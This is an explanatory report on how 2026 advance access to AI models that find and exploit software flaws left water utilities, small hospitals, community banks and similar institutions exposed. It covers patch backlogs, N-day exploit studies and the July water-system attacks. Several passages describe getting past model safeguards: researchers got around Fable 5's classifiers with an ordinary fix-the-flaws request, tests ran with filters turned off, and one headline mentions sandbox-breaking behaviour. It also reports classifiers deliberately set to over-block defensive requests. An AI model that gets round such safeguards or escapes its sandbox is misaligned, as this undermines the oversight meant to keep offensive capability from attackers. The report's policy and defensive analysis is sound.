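# Preparing under-resourced sectors before powerful AI models are released

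## Early access to powerful models in 2026 and who was left out

Advance access is the use of an AI model, or of help based on it, before general release, when the model becomes available to any paying customer or member of the public. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, and its competitor OpenAI had built models that could find and exploit flaws in software. In 2026 they gave selected organisations advance access so that these organisations could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Large technology companies and large American banks got access first. Most water utilities, rural hospitals, community banks, schools, local governments and charities got it late or not at all. Many of these are under-resourced institutions, meaning that they provide a service people depend on but have few or no security staff and little money for security.

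### Flaws, patches and dual use

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, for instance to crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, but it works only after the people who run the software install it. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the developers do not yet know about, so they have not written a patch for it.

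Software flaws can survive for many years because few people have had the skill to find them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that opened the year's events, describes some that its model Claude Mythos Preview found. One had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program for encoding and decoding video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could gain complete control of the machine. The maintainers have since patched all of these.

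A capability is dual-use when it serves both harmful and beneficial ends. In the search for software flaws, the two uses overlap almost completely. A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often builds an exploit to show that the flaw is serious. An attacker takes the same steps except for the repair. Much therefore depends on who searches first and how quickly the patch reaches the machines that need it. The argument for advance access is that it lets defenders search first. The preparation window is the time between defenders' first access or warning and the day attackers can use a comparable capability.

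Most claims about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, which sells it, but there is also outside evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The same work would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, according to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*. Researchers at UC Berkeley gave the model 898 known vulnerabilities, and it exploited 157. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was not far behind, with 120 (Cleaveland, 2026, *Project Kaleidoscope*).

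### April and May: software makers and large banks

In March 2026, Anthropic inadvertently made public a draft blog post about its Mythos model. The draft described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities, and shares in several security companies fell by between 5 and 11 per cent after the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic formally announced the model on 7 April 2026, saying that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and would instead supply it to the members of a defensive programme, Project Glasswing.

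Anthropic's eleven launch partners in the programme were cloud, software and device companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft), makers of chips and network equipment (Broadcom, Cisco, Nvidia), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), one bank (JPMorganChase) and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model, and donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

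Early access went to organisations that build or maintain critical software. This made sense because a repair to a widely used operating system can, in principle, benefit everyone who runs it. But school districts and small water utilities mostly buy their software from others, so nearly all such institutions lacked early access on 7 April.

Banks were the first to complain about who had access. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) cites sources who said that Bank of America had been in the programme from the start, though Anthropic had not named it, and that Citigroup was testing Mythos internally. The chief executives of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs confirmed in April that their banks also had the model. Some banks without it asked whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. Senior banking and regulatory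 sources in Europe knew of no European institution with access.

Sources told Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain that Anthropic planned to extend access to Mythos to European and British banks within days or weeks (*Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*). Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have access so that they could compete on equal terms. Access came more slowly than the sources expected, at least in Britain. At the end of May, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that UK banks had still not worked out access (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*).

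Barclays had to wait for access, and community banks had even less power to get it sooner. ICBA (2026), the association of American community banks, reported on 15 April that it had approached members of Project Glasswing on behalf of its banks. On 1 May Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks "of all sizes" had expressed concern about access. She also praised a meeting on the subject to which the Treasury secretary and the Fed's chairman had invited the largest banks.

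Until the second half of May, Anthropic's confidentiality terms also limited what Glasswing members could tell outsiders. The company then loosened the terms so that members could share their findings with community and regional banks, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, welcomed the change, saying that a large hospital or utility with Mythos should be free to warn smaller peers that run the same systems. Such warnings cost little and are useful even to institutions without access to the model, provided someone there can act on them.

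There was a reasonable argument for limiting access to Mythos. Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats, pointed to Cobalt Strike, a legitimate product for simulating intrusions. Criminals have abused it since 2012, including against healthcare organisations, and Health-ISAC and its partners did not make real headway against them until 2023. If Mythos leaked in the same way, hospitals would be among the victims. Yet TechTarget notes that Health-ISAC also expected autonomous tools of this sort to spread worldwide by late 2026. Together, these points suggest that small hospitals needed help soon, but that giving each of them the unrestricted model was a poor way to provide it.

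OpenAI ran a parallel programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and had a restricted version of GPT-5.5 for security work. International Monetary Fund experts quoted by Kutler and Weldon thought that OpenAI assumed attacks would grow and that it put more emphasis on equipping defenders quickly and at scale. Gottheimer asked OpenAI to give participants in its programme the same freedom to share findings.

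### June: a wider circle, a general release and a suspension

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had underrepresented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and said that the second covered them.

Anthropic chose organisations whose code, if attacked, could lead to catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were vendors, the companies and nonprofits that maintain software on which others rely. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gained access. Some water utilities and hospitals may have been included, but an attack on a town's water supplier or a 25-bed hospital would affect far fewer than 100 million people.

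In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" will probably need the strongest models and tools for defence. It had by then given access to about 200 organisations, or about one in a thousand even if the total is only 200,000. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

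On 9 June, nine weeks after launching Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first generally available Mythos-class model, meaning one about as capable as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how soon this came after the company had held that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The public did not get the ability to find and exploit flaws, however. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners, but Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When a request concerns cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it.

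Anthropic set these classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so they blocked requests to find vulnerabilities even when the purpose might be defensive. A rural clinic with a subscription could use Fable 5 for almost anything except the work that Glasswing partners had Mythos for. While the safeguards held, the release gave both attackers and small defenders little that was new.

At about this time, Anthropic also invited states and other government agencies to join a cyber defence group, with $100,000 in credits, but capped membership at 100, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). The fifty states alone could take half the places, leaving few for cities, counties and school districts.

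On Friday 12 June, ten days after Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security, the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. A conscientious defender would make the same request, so this is an example of dual use. Anthropic, which was a party to the dispute, maintained that weaker public models could find the same flaws.

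On 26 June the US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other domestic and international partners. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Small institutions given a head start could also lose their advance access in an afternoon because of a decision made outside the programme, and they are less likely than a large bank to have staff and other tools to fall back on.

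### August to November: finished tools and open applications

Over the summer Anthropic began to offer the model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), dated 21 August, argues that the danger is greatest when users can steer the model directly, and that someone who can only receive a patch or an alert can do much less harm. Enterprise customers could therefore run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to approve. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security and said it was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their existing products.

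For under-resourced institutions, the plan to build Mythos into existing products matters more than Claude Security. A utility that buys its control software usually has no code of its own to scan, but it may well pay for a monitoring service. If that service runs on Mythos, the utility benefits without applying for anything. In August this work was still at an early stage and had no set date.

Anthropic opened applications more widely on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security teams looser restrictions on its less powerful models. The merged programme has three levels. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), security teams at businesses, nonprofits, universities and government organisations can apply for the first level, Defense Access, as possibly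 can operators of critical infrastructure and smaller security firms. Anthropic aims to answer within a few days. Red Team Access also allows authorised simulated attacks. Specialized Access, the least restricted level, is for a limited group that tests systems such as power grids. Existing Glasswing members, who had by then reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, moved into Specialized Access.

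Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 through 50 trials of multistage cyber operations. With no verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that all three access levels also include Mythos 5.1.

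From October, a food bank or a county hospital could in principle apply for a Mythos-class model, but the programme is for security teams. An organisation without a security team has nobody to fill in the form or work through the findings.

The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent, up from 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). The same table includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, so Anthropic was not the only company in the field. Fable 5.2, the public version, blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor in early testing, though it still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger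 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Mythos now cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (the chunks of text by which developers bill), down from $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview in April.

Price and permission are obstacles that are shrinking by themselves, but they are probably not the only ones. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, one of the best-equipped security companies in the world, said that his team spent a weekend working out how to use Mythos before looking for any bugs, and had to build "a whole methodology" around it, as quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*. The first Glasswing members also shared methods with one another and brought in third parties to sort the model's findings. Cleaveland, writing four days before Fable 5 appeared, argued that free tools and credits would not be enough for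 dentists' offices, volunteer fire departments and rural electric co-ops, because the problem is more about people than about technology. A water utility with two operators and no security staff would probably never use a Mythos account. What would give such an institution a comparable head start?

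## Whether fixes made by large firms protect small institutions

Small institutions may not need a head start of their own. A utility with two operators did not write its web browser, its email program or the software that runs its pumps. If their makers find and repair the flaws first, the utility benefits without needing a Mythos account. This is the best argument against a separate programme for small institutions. If it holds, nearly all the effort should go to software makers, and very little to the many organisations that use their software.

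### The case for repair at the source

The same flaw is present in every copy of a program, so one repair by the maker can replace thousands of repairs by users. Most users could not make the repair themselves because they do not have the source code, the text that programmers write and change. Anthropic uses this reasoning when it claims that repairs to its partners' code reduce the risk for the many organisations that depend on that code, and so for billions of people.

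About a month into Glasswing, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

Many such repairs reach small institutions without any effort from them. Browsers and operating systems can update themselves. When a school keeps its email and files with a cloud provider, the provider patches the servers and the school has nothing to install. The vendors that joined Glasswing in June may now begin repairs in more specialised products too. Large banks are also free to warn community banks about flaws in products they share.

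Fixing flaws at the source also means fewer people need access to a dangerous model. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Thousands of accounts at clinics and town halls, with weak passwords and unmonitored logs, would give thieves many more targets.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

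How much these fixes protect small institutions depends on what happens between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of a patch. One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library, which is a component that other programs include. Billions of devices use it. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked legitimate to visitors. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

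Finding flaws is now the easy part of securing software. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and listed 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical severity.

People have to validate the findings. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real but confirmed high or critical severity for only 1,094. The "real" findings include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers will not fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

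The next step is disclosure, in which someone reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, who by convention have 90 days before the details become public. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs that forced bug-reporting programmes to close, including the one for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

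Maintainers then have to write the patch, which took two weeks on average for a high or critical flaw. Of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers had patched 75. Across all severities, it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97, according to text from its vulnerability disclosure dashboard that Openwall (2026) reproduced. The dashboard's latest figures (Anthropic, 2026) are from 2 November and include flaws found by other Claude models.

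| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most of the reports were still inside their 90-day period. That period had ended well before November for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, more than 900 would still lack one, minus any duplicates Anthropic has since removed and any patches it has missed. Many other flaws are still waiting to be disclosed. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 flaws had reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic attributes much of the delay to limited capacity. It sent the other 3,225 reports directly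 to maintainers, without an independent check.

These numbers come from the company that sells the model, and outsiders have had trouble reconciling them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. The company also keeps a public ledger of individual findings. After a late August update, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. He also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. The backlog may therefore be less dangerous than it looks, although outsiders cannot tell by how much.

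Companies patch their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic said many Glasswing partners were also using Mythos to write patches, and that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the repaired software. The patching bottleneck among software makers may well ease.

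All these counts cover only the period up to when the maker publishes a patch. Anthropic notes that publication does not guarantee wide installation, and it gives no figure for how many machines have been patched. Suppose that a water utility's pumps connect to the office through a small gateway device that contains the wolfSSL library. The gateway's maker has to build the corrected version of wolfSSL into its own update and offer it to customers. The utility's staff may not know that the device contains wolfSSL, so they may not realize that a public notice about the library applies to them. If a gateway update is released, an operator has to hear of it, choose a time when the pumps can do without the connection, install it and check that everything still works.

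Small institutions play no part in finding, validating or disclosing vulnerabilities, or in writing patches, and they don't need to. They also don't need to do much to update a browser on an office computer. But for equipment that does not update itself, the fix depends on a diligent supplier and on someone at the institution with the time and skill to install it.

### Equipment without patches and weaknesses without flaws

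Some equipment will never receive a patch. Just Security notes that some schools, hospitals and utilities cannot afford to replace old products for which no patches are available. Operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and breakers, often stays in service for decades. If researchers find a flaw in a controller whose maker has stopped supporting it, they can warn the owner, but the owner must still pay to replace it, cut it off from other networks or accept the risk.

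Many intrusions do not need a software flaw in the first place. A misconfiguration is a weakness that comes from how someone set a system up, such as a missing second login step (multi-factor authentication). The product works as its maker intended, so there is nothing for the maker to patch. Misconfigurations played a part in all five of these well-known attacks on infrastructure:

| Incident | Software flaw | Misconfiguration |
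|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, United States (2021) | No major one | Remote access without multi-factor authentication |
| Ukrainian power grid (2015 and 2016) | Flaws in Windows | Poor separation between networks; remote access tools in the control system |
| Triton, against an industrial safety system (2017) | No major one | Safety system exposed to the office network; weak workstation security |
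| Dragonfly 2.0, against the energy sector (2015–2018) | Flaws in the software of less secure suppliers | No multi-factor authentication on some systems |
| Iranian attacks on Israeli water systems (2020) | No major one | Remote management exposed to outsiders, with weak login checks |

Three of the five attacks involved no major software flaw, and in the other two, the Ukrainian and Dragonfly attacks, misconfiguration seems to have been the larger problem. Even if Glasswing had existed in 2021 and had removed every flaw from Colonial Pipeline's software, the intruders could still have got in through the same remote login. Anthropic itself recommends multi-factor authentication, safer default settings and thorough logs because they improve security without depending on any particular patch.

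Five famous cases are not a representative sample, and the pattern they show may be changing. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes a yearly analysis of data breaches. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that in the 2026 edition, exploitation of software vulnerabilities accounted for 31 per cent of incidents and abuse of stolen credentials for 13 per cent, the first time in 19 years that stolen credentials had not ranked first. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the period as November 2024 to October 2025, so software flaws had already become the most common way in before Mythos existed. A planner who relied on the table alone would put too little into patching. Even so, more than two-thirds of Verizon's incidents had other causes, and better code upstream would not have prevented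 most of them.

### How a patch can endanger those who install it late

Upstream repair can also increase the risk for users who have not installed the patch. A patch changes the code where the flaw is, so anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. A flaw that is public but that only some users have patched is called an N-day. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the patch "provides a roadmap to the bug" and that N-days cause a large fraction of real-world harm.

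Xiao and her co-authors at Anthropic tested how quickly a model can turn a security patch into a working exploit. They gave Mythos Preview 18 patches for part of Firefox. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* reports that the model produced eight working exploits, the first within an hour of the patch becoming available. The Firefox release that would deliver the patch to users was still 18 days away.

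They also tried 21 vulnerabilities in the core of Windows, for which the model had no source code. It crashed the system with 18 of them. It also built exploits for eight that gave an ordinary user higher privileges, all within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek, a trade publication. Windows patches typically take about seven days to reach 90 per cent of enrolled devices, so even users with well-run automatic updates could be exposed for most of a week.

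*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the Berkeley-led test on 898 known vulnerabilities, covers more software. Of these flaws, 520 came from ordinary programs, 185 from the browser component that runs code on web pages and 193 from the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a description and an input that triggered the fault. It had two hours to turn these into an exploit that ran unauthorised code on a test machine. An attempt counted only if the model used the flaw it was given, because the models quite often found a different one and used that instead.

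Mythos Preview had 157 successes, GPT-5.5 had 120, GPT-5.4 had 54, and Claude Opus 4.6, which also had a two-hour limit, had 15. The test shows what a model can do once a flaw is public knowledge, but it does not directly show how well a model works from a patch, because the researchers withheld the patches by default.

Real attackers would face obstacles that the models did not face in these tests. The researchers had switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory. When they reran the successful cases with these defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 and GPT-5.5 in 21. They had also arranged to test the models without the developers' safeguards. With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any run. A criminal would therefore need to get around the filters, steal access or wait for a comparable model without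 them.

In other respects the counts are probably too low. Some of the 898 flaws cannot be exploited. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the researchers privately estimated the exploitable share at 60 to 70 per cent, which would mean that Mythos Preview succeeded with about 27 per cent of the exploitable flaws. In a longer trial, it was still producing new exploits well after the second hour. Later models also do better. The security vendor Penligent cites a result of 33.7 per cent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, though with longer runs than in the original test.

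A patch can leave a small institution more exposed until it is installed. Suppose a software maker releases a patch for a flaw that perhaps nobody else knew about. A school's laptops install it overnight and are safer than they were before the release. A clinic's imaging server has to wait for a technician who visits once a quarter. By the next day, anyone with a capable model that lacks safeguards may have an exploit, and the server will be open to it for weeks. Glasswing also increases the number of patches, so the technician has more to install at each visit.

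Flaws are still worth fixing, because an attacker with a Mythos-class model could find many of them without a patch to work from, which would expose the school as well as the clinic. Historically, attackers exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security. But that share was low partly because exploits took experts a lot of time, which the new models reduce. Faster upstream fixes still lower the total risk, but a larger share of the remaining risk falls on institutions that install them late.

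### Sceptics about the new models

Some specialists think the effect of Mythos has been overstated, in which case small institutions may have less reason to hurry. The best-known case is curl, one of the most heavily audited codebases in the world, which its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one turned out to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in software exploitation more to organisations falling behind with patches than to AI, though they expect new models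 to make it worse.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in June and took a position between the two camps. It was unsure how much Mythos Preview had helped in finding flaws. The number of high and critical vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Glasswing had also paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found the same flaws with the same budget. For exploiting flaws, Epoch AI saw a clear jump, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

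The disputed part concerns small institutions least. A clinic that installs patches late is in danger from flaws that are already public. Its risk depends on how easily attackers can exploit those flaws, and the evidence that this has changed is strong. The sceptics also point out that organisations were failing to keep up before Mythos arrived, which strengthens the case for helping them install patches. SecurityWeek reports that, in Verizon's data, organisations fully patched only 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. Help with that backlog would be worthwhile even if Mythos were no better than its predecessors.

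### Moving to large providers

If installing fixes is the weak point, a small institution could try to run as little software as possible that needs them. Just Security expects that many organisations may move to cloud and other services run by a limited number of trusted companies, which have advance access to powerful models and use them to strengthen their defences. A county that closes its own mail server and rents email from such a company no longer has to patch that server. It also benefits from the provider's security staff, whom it could not afford to hire. For ordinary office work, this is probably the best single step many small institutions could take.

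The shift would make small institutions dependent on their providers. Just Security warns that it would concentrate responsibility in a few large companies. One flaw or outage at a provider could then stop work at thousands of schools and clinics at once, whereas before each would have failed separately. An institution that has given up its servers and the person who ran them will also find it hard to leave if the price rises or the terms change. Contracts should therefore at least let institutions take their data out in a usable form, and institutions should keep some way to work during an outage.

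Some equipment also cannot move to the cloud, such as pump controllers and hospital scanners, because it has to be where the pump or the patient is. Customers that do move still manage their own accounts, so an employee who reuses a password and has no two-factor authentication is about as exposed as before, even on the best-defended cloud service.

The upstream argument therefore holds for much of what small institutions use. If vendors get through their backlog, repair at the source removes most of the risk from flaws in supported products that update themselves or run on a provider's servers. A charity with a few laptops and rented email needs little else except help with its accounts and settings. Upstream repair does not remove the risk from old equipment without patches, misconfigurations, or products that someone must update by hand. For products updated by hand, releasing a fix can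 shorten the time before an attack. How much an institution needs its own head start depends on how much of its service runs on systems that upstream repair leaves exposed, and on whether it has anyone to look after them.

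## The sectors least able to prepare on their own

Seven groups in the United States have exposed systems and few people to look after them, though the levels of exposure and staffing vary widely. The table gives rounded counts based on those of the federal agencies that regulate, register or survey each group, except for the cooperatives figure, which comes from their national association. The staffing column is less precise because the information available outside the water sector is mostly descriptive.

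| Sector | Number in the United States | Technical staff at a typical small one | Old or specialised equipment | Who supplies the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and wastewater utilities | 50,000 community water systems; 16,000 public wastewater plants | One to three, in several roles | Controllers for pumps, valves and chemical dosing | Makers of industrial controllers; local contractors |
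| Rural and small hospitals | 1,400 "critical access" hospitals, plus other small ones | A few generalists | Scanners, patient monitors, drug pumps | Health-record companies; device makers |
| Community banks and credit unions | Roughly 4,000 of each | A small team, often with hired help | Older account-keeping software, cash machines | A few "core banking" companies |
| Local governments and schools | 91,000, including 12,500 school districts | None to a handful | Emergency dispatch, tax and court records | Specialist vendors; online education platforms |
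| Small electric cooperatives | Nearly 900 cooperatives of all sizes | A small team | Substation controls, remote meters | Equipment makers; jointly owned service companies |
| Community nonprofits | Around 1.5 million registered charities of all sizes | Usually none | Ageing laptops | Cloud and fundraising companies |
| Volunteer open-source maintainers | Unknown | One or a few volunteers | Old code | Themselves |

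### Water and wastewater utilities

Published counts of American water systems differ by half or more. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* gives 152,000 public water systems, while MeriTalk (2026) quotes Philip Stupak, a former assistant national cyber director, as saying there are about 100,000 water districts. The larger figure uses the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) definition, which covers any supply that serves at least 25 people for 60 days a year, including campgrounds, motels and factories with their own wells. Only about 50,000 are community systems, which serve the same people all year, and roughly nine in ten of those serve 10,000 people or fewer. Stupak's number matches none of the official categories. A planner budgeting for a programme should start from the 50,000 community systems and the 16,000 wastewater plants, allowing for some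 overlap because many towns run both.

According to Stupak, small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who do several jobs each and rely heavily on contractors. Cavendish, a town in Vermont, has two operators for its water and wastewater. In NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), one of them, Chris Hughes, called himself "the only door" between Iranian hackers and the town's water system. Operators like him also deal with storms, breakdowns and squirrels that chew through wires.

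The equipment they look after includes programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and operate pumps and valves. Some operational technology has been running for 25 or 30 years, since before anyone expected to connect it to the internet. Staff can't patch a controller until the manufacturer has certified the fix.

Utilities connected these machines to the internet largely to save labour. Remote and automated operation lets the treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, run with less than half the staff it would need offline, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers*. The equipment is exposed partly because utilities lack staff, and disconnecting it would mean paying more wages every year. Some utilities accept that cost. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which supplies about 135,000 people, has always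 refused to connect its controls to the outside world, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this largely protected it from the attacks of summer 2026.

#### The July attacks

Between 26 and 28 July 2026, towns in Minnesota and then elsewhere began to lose control of their water equipment. According to an FBI and EPA alert of 30 July, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the intruders reached controllers directly exposed to the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords, so that staff could no longer monitor or operate the equipment. The FBI had seen this on only two models, Rockwell Automation's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. At least one organisation also found changes to the program its controllers run. Outside contractors had given several victims similar network set-ups, which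 may have let the intruders reuse a successful method at many sites.

In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump was not working. The town drew on a storage tank and asked residents to save water during the couple of hours staff needed to take manual control of the pump. In New Jersey, two utilities switched to manual operation without interrupting service. The most serious case was in Clayton County, near Atlanta, where the attackers locked out operators and shut down a pump station, and water pressure fell. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, so officials told residents to boil their water until tests a few hours later showed it was safe.

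The FBI knew of incidents at water systems in at least seven states by 30 July. Five days later, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) raised the number to at least a dozen, and CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* gave the same figure, also from sources. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, later compiled the public reports and listed 55 attacks in nine states, so some of the dozen states have no publicly documented attack. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) counts 36 in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one each in five other states. CSIS rated the Georgia attack as medium severity and all the others as lower.

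The attribution to Iran, with which the United States had been at war since February, is tentative. US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definitive conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026) reports that President Trump said he did not think it was an Iranian attack, and one of the Inquirer's sources thought officials might be reluctant to contradict him in public. The 30 July alert names no culprit, but an advisory from the EPA and other agencies earlier in the year explicitly blamed Iran-affiliated actors for attacks on similar equipment. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a group calling itself APT Iran claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attacks, but it also made other large claims, and state officials were not sure that a single actor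 was responsible. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* argues that Iran is the likely culprit, based on its past choice of targets.

How the attack was carried out matters more to a planner than who was behind it. The alert mentions neither AI nor a newly discovered software flaw, and its main advice is to take controllers off the open internet and give them strong passwords. Access to Mythos would have done little for Braham. Nor was it enough that the FBI and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had warned about such controllers only days earlier. WaterISAC, through which the sector shares warnings, has about 400 members, so most of the 50,000 community systems would have to hear of a threat some other way.

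#### The August advisory on AI-assisted attacks

On 19 August, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) described a separate campaign in which attackers did use AI. The S7 series is a family of controllers made by the German company Siemens. The unnamed attackers were using internet scanning services to find exposed S7 controllers in the United States. They then used AI to turn public information about these controllers into attack scripts. The scripts look like ordinary monitoring tools and use a freely available software library that can read and change a controller's memory and programs. They exploit publicly known flaws and passwords that owners never set or changed.

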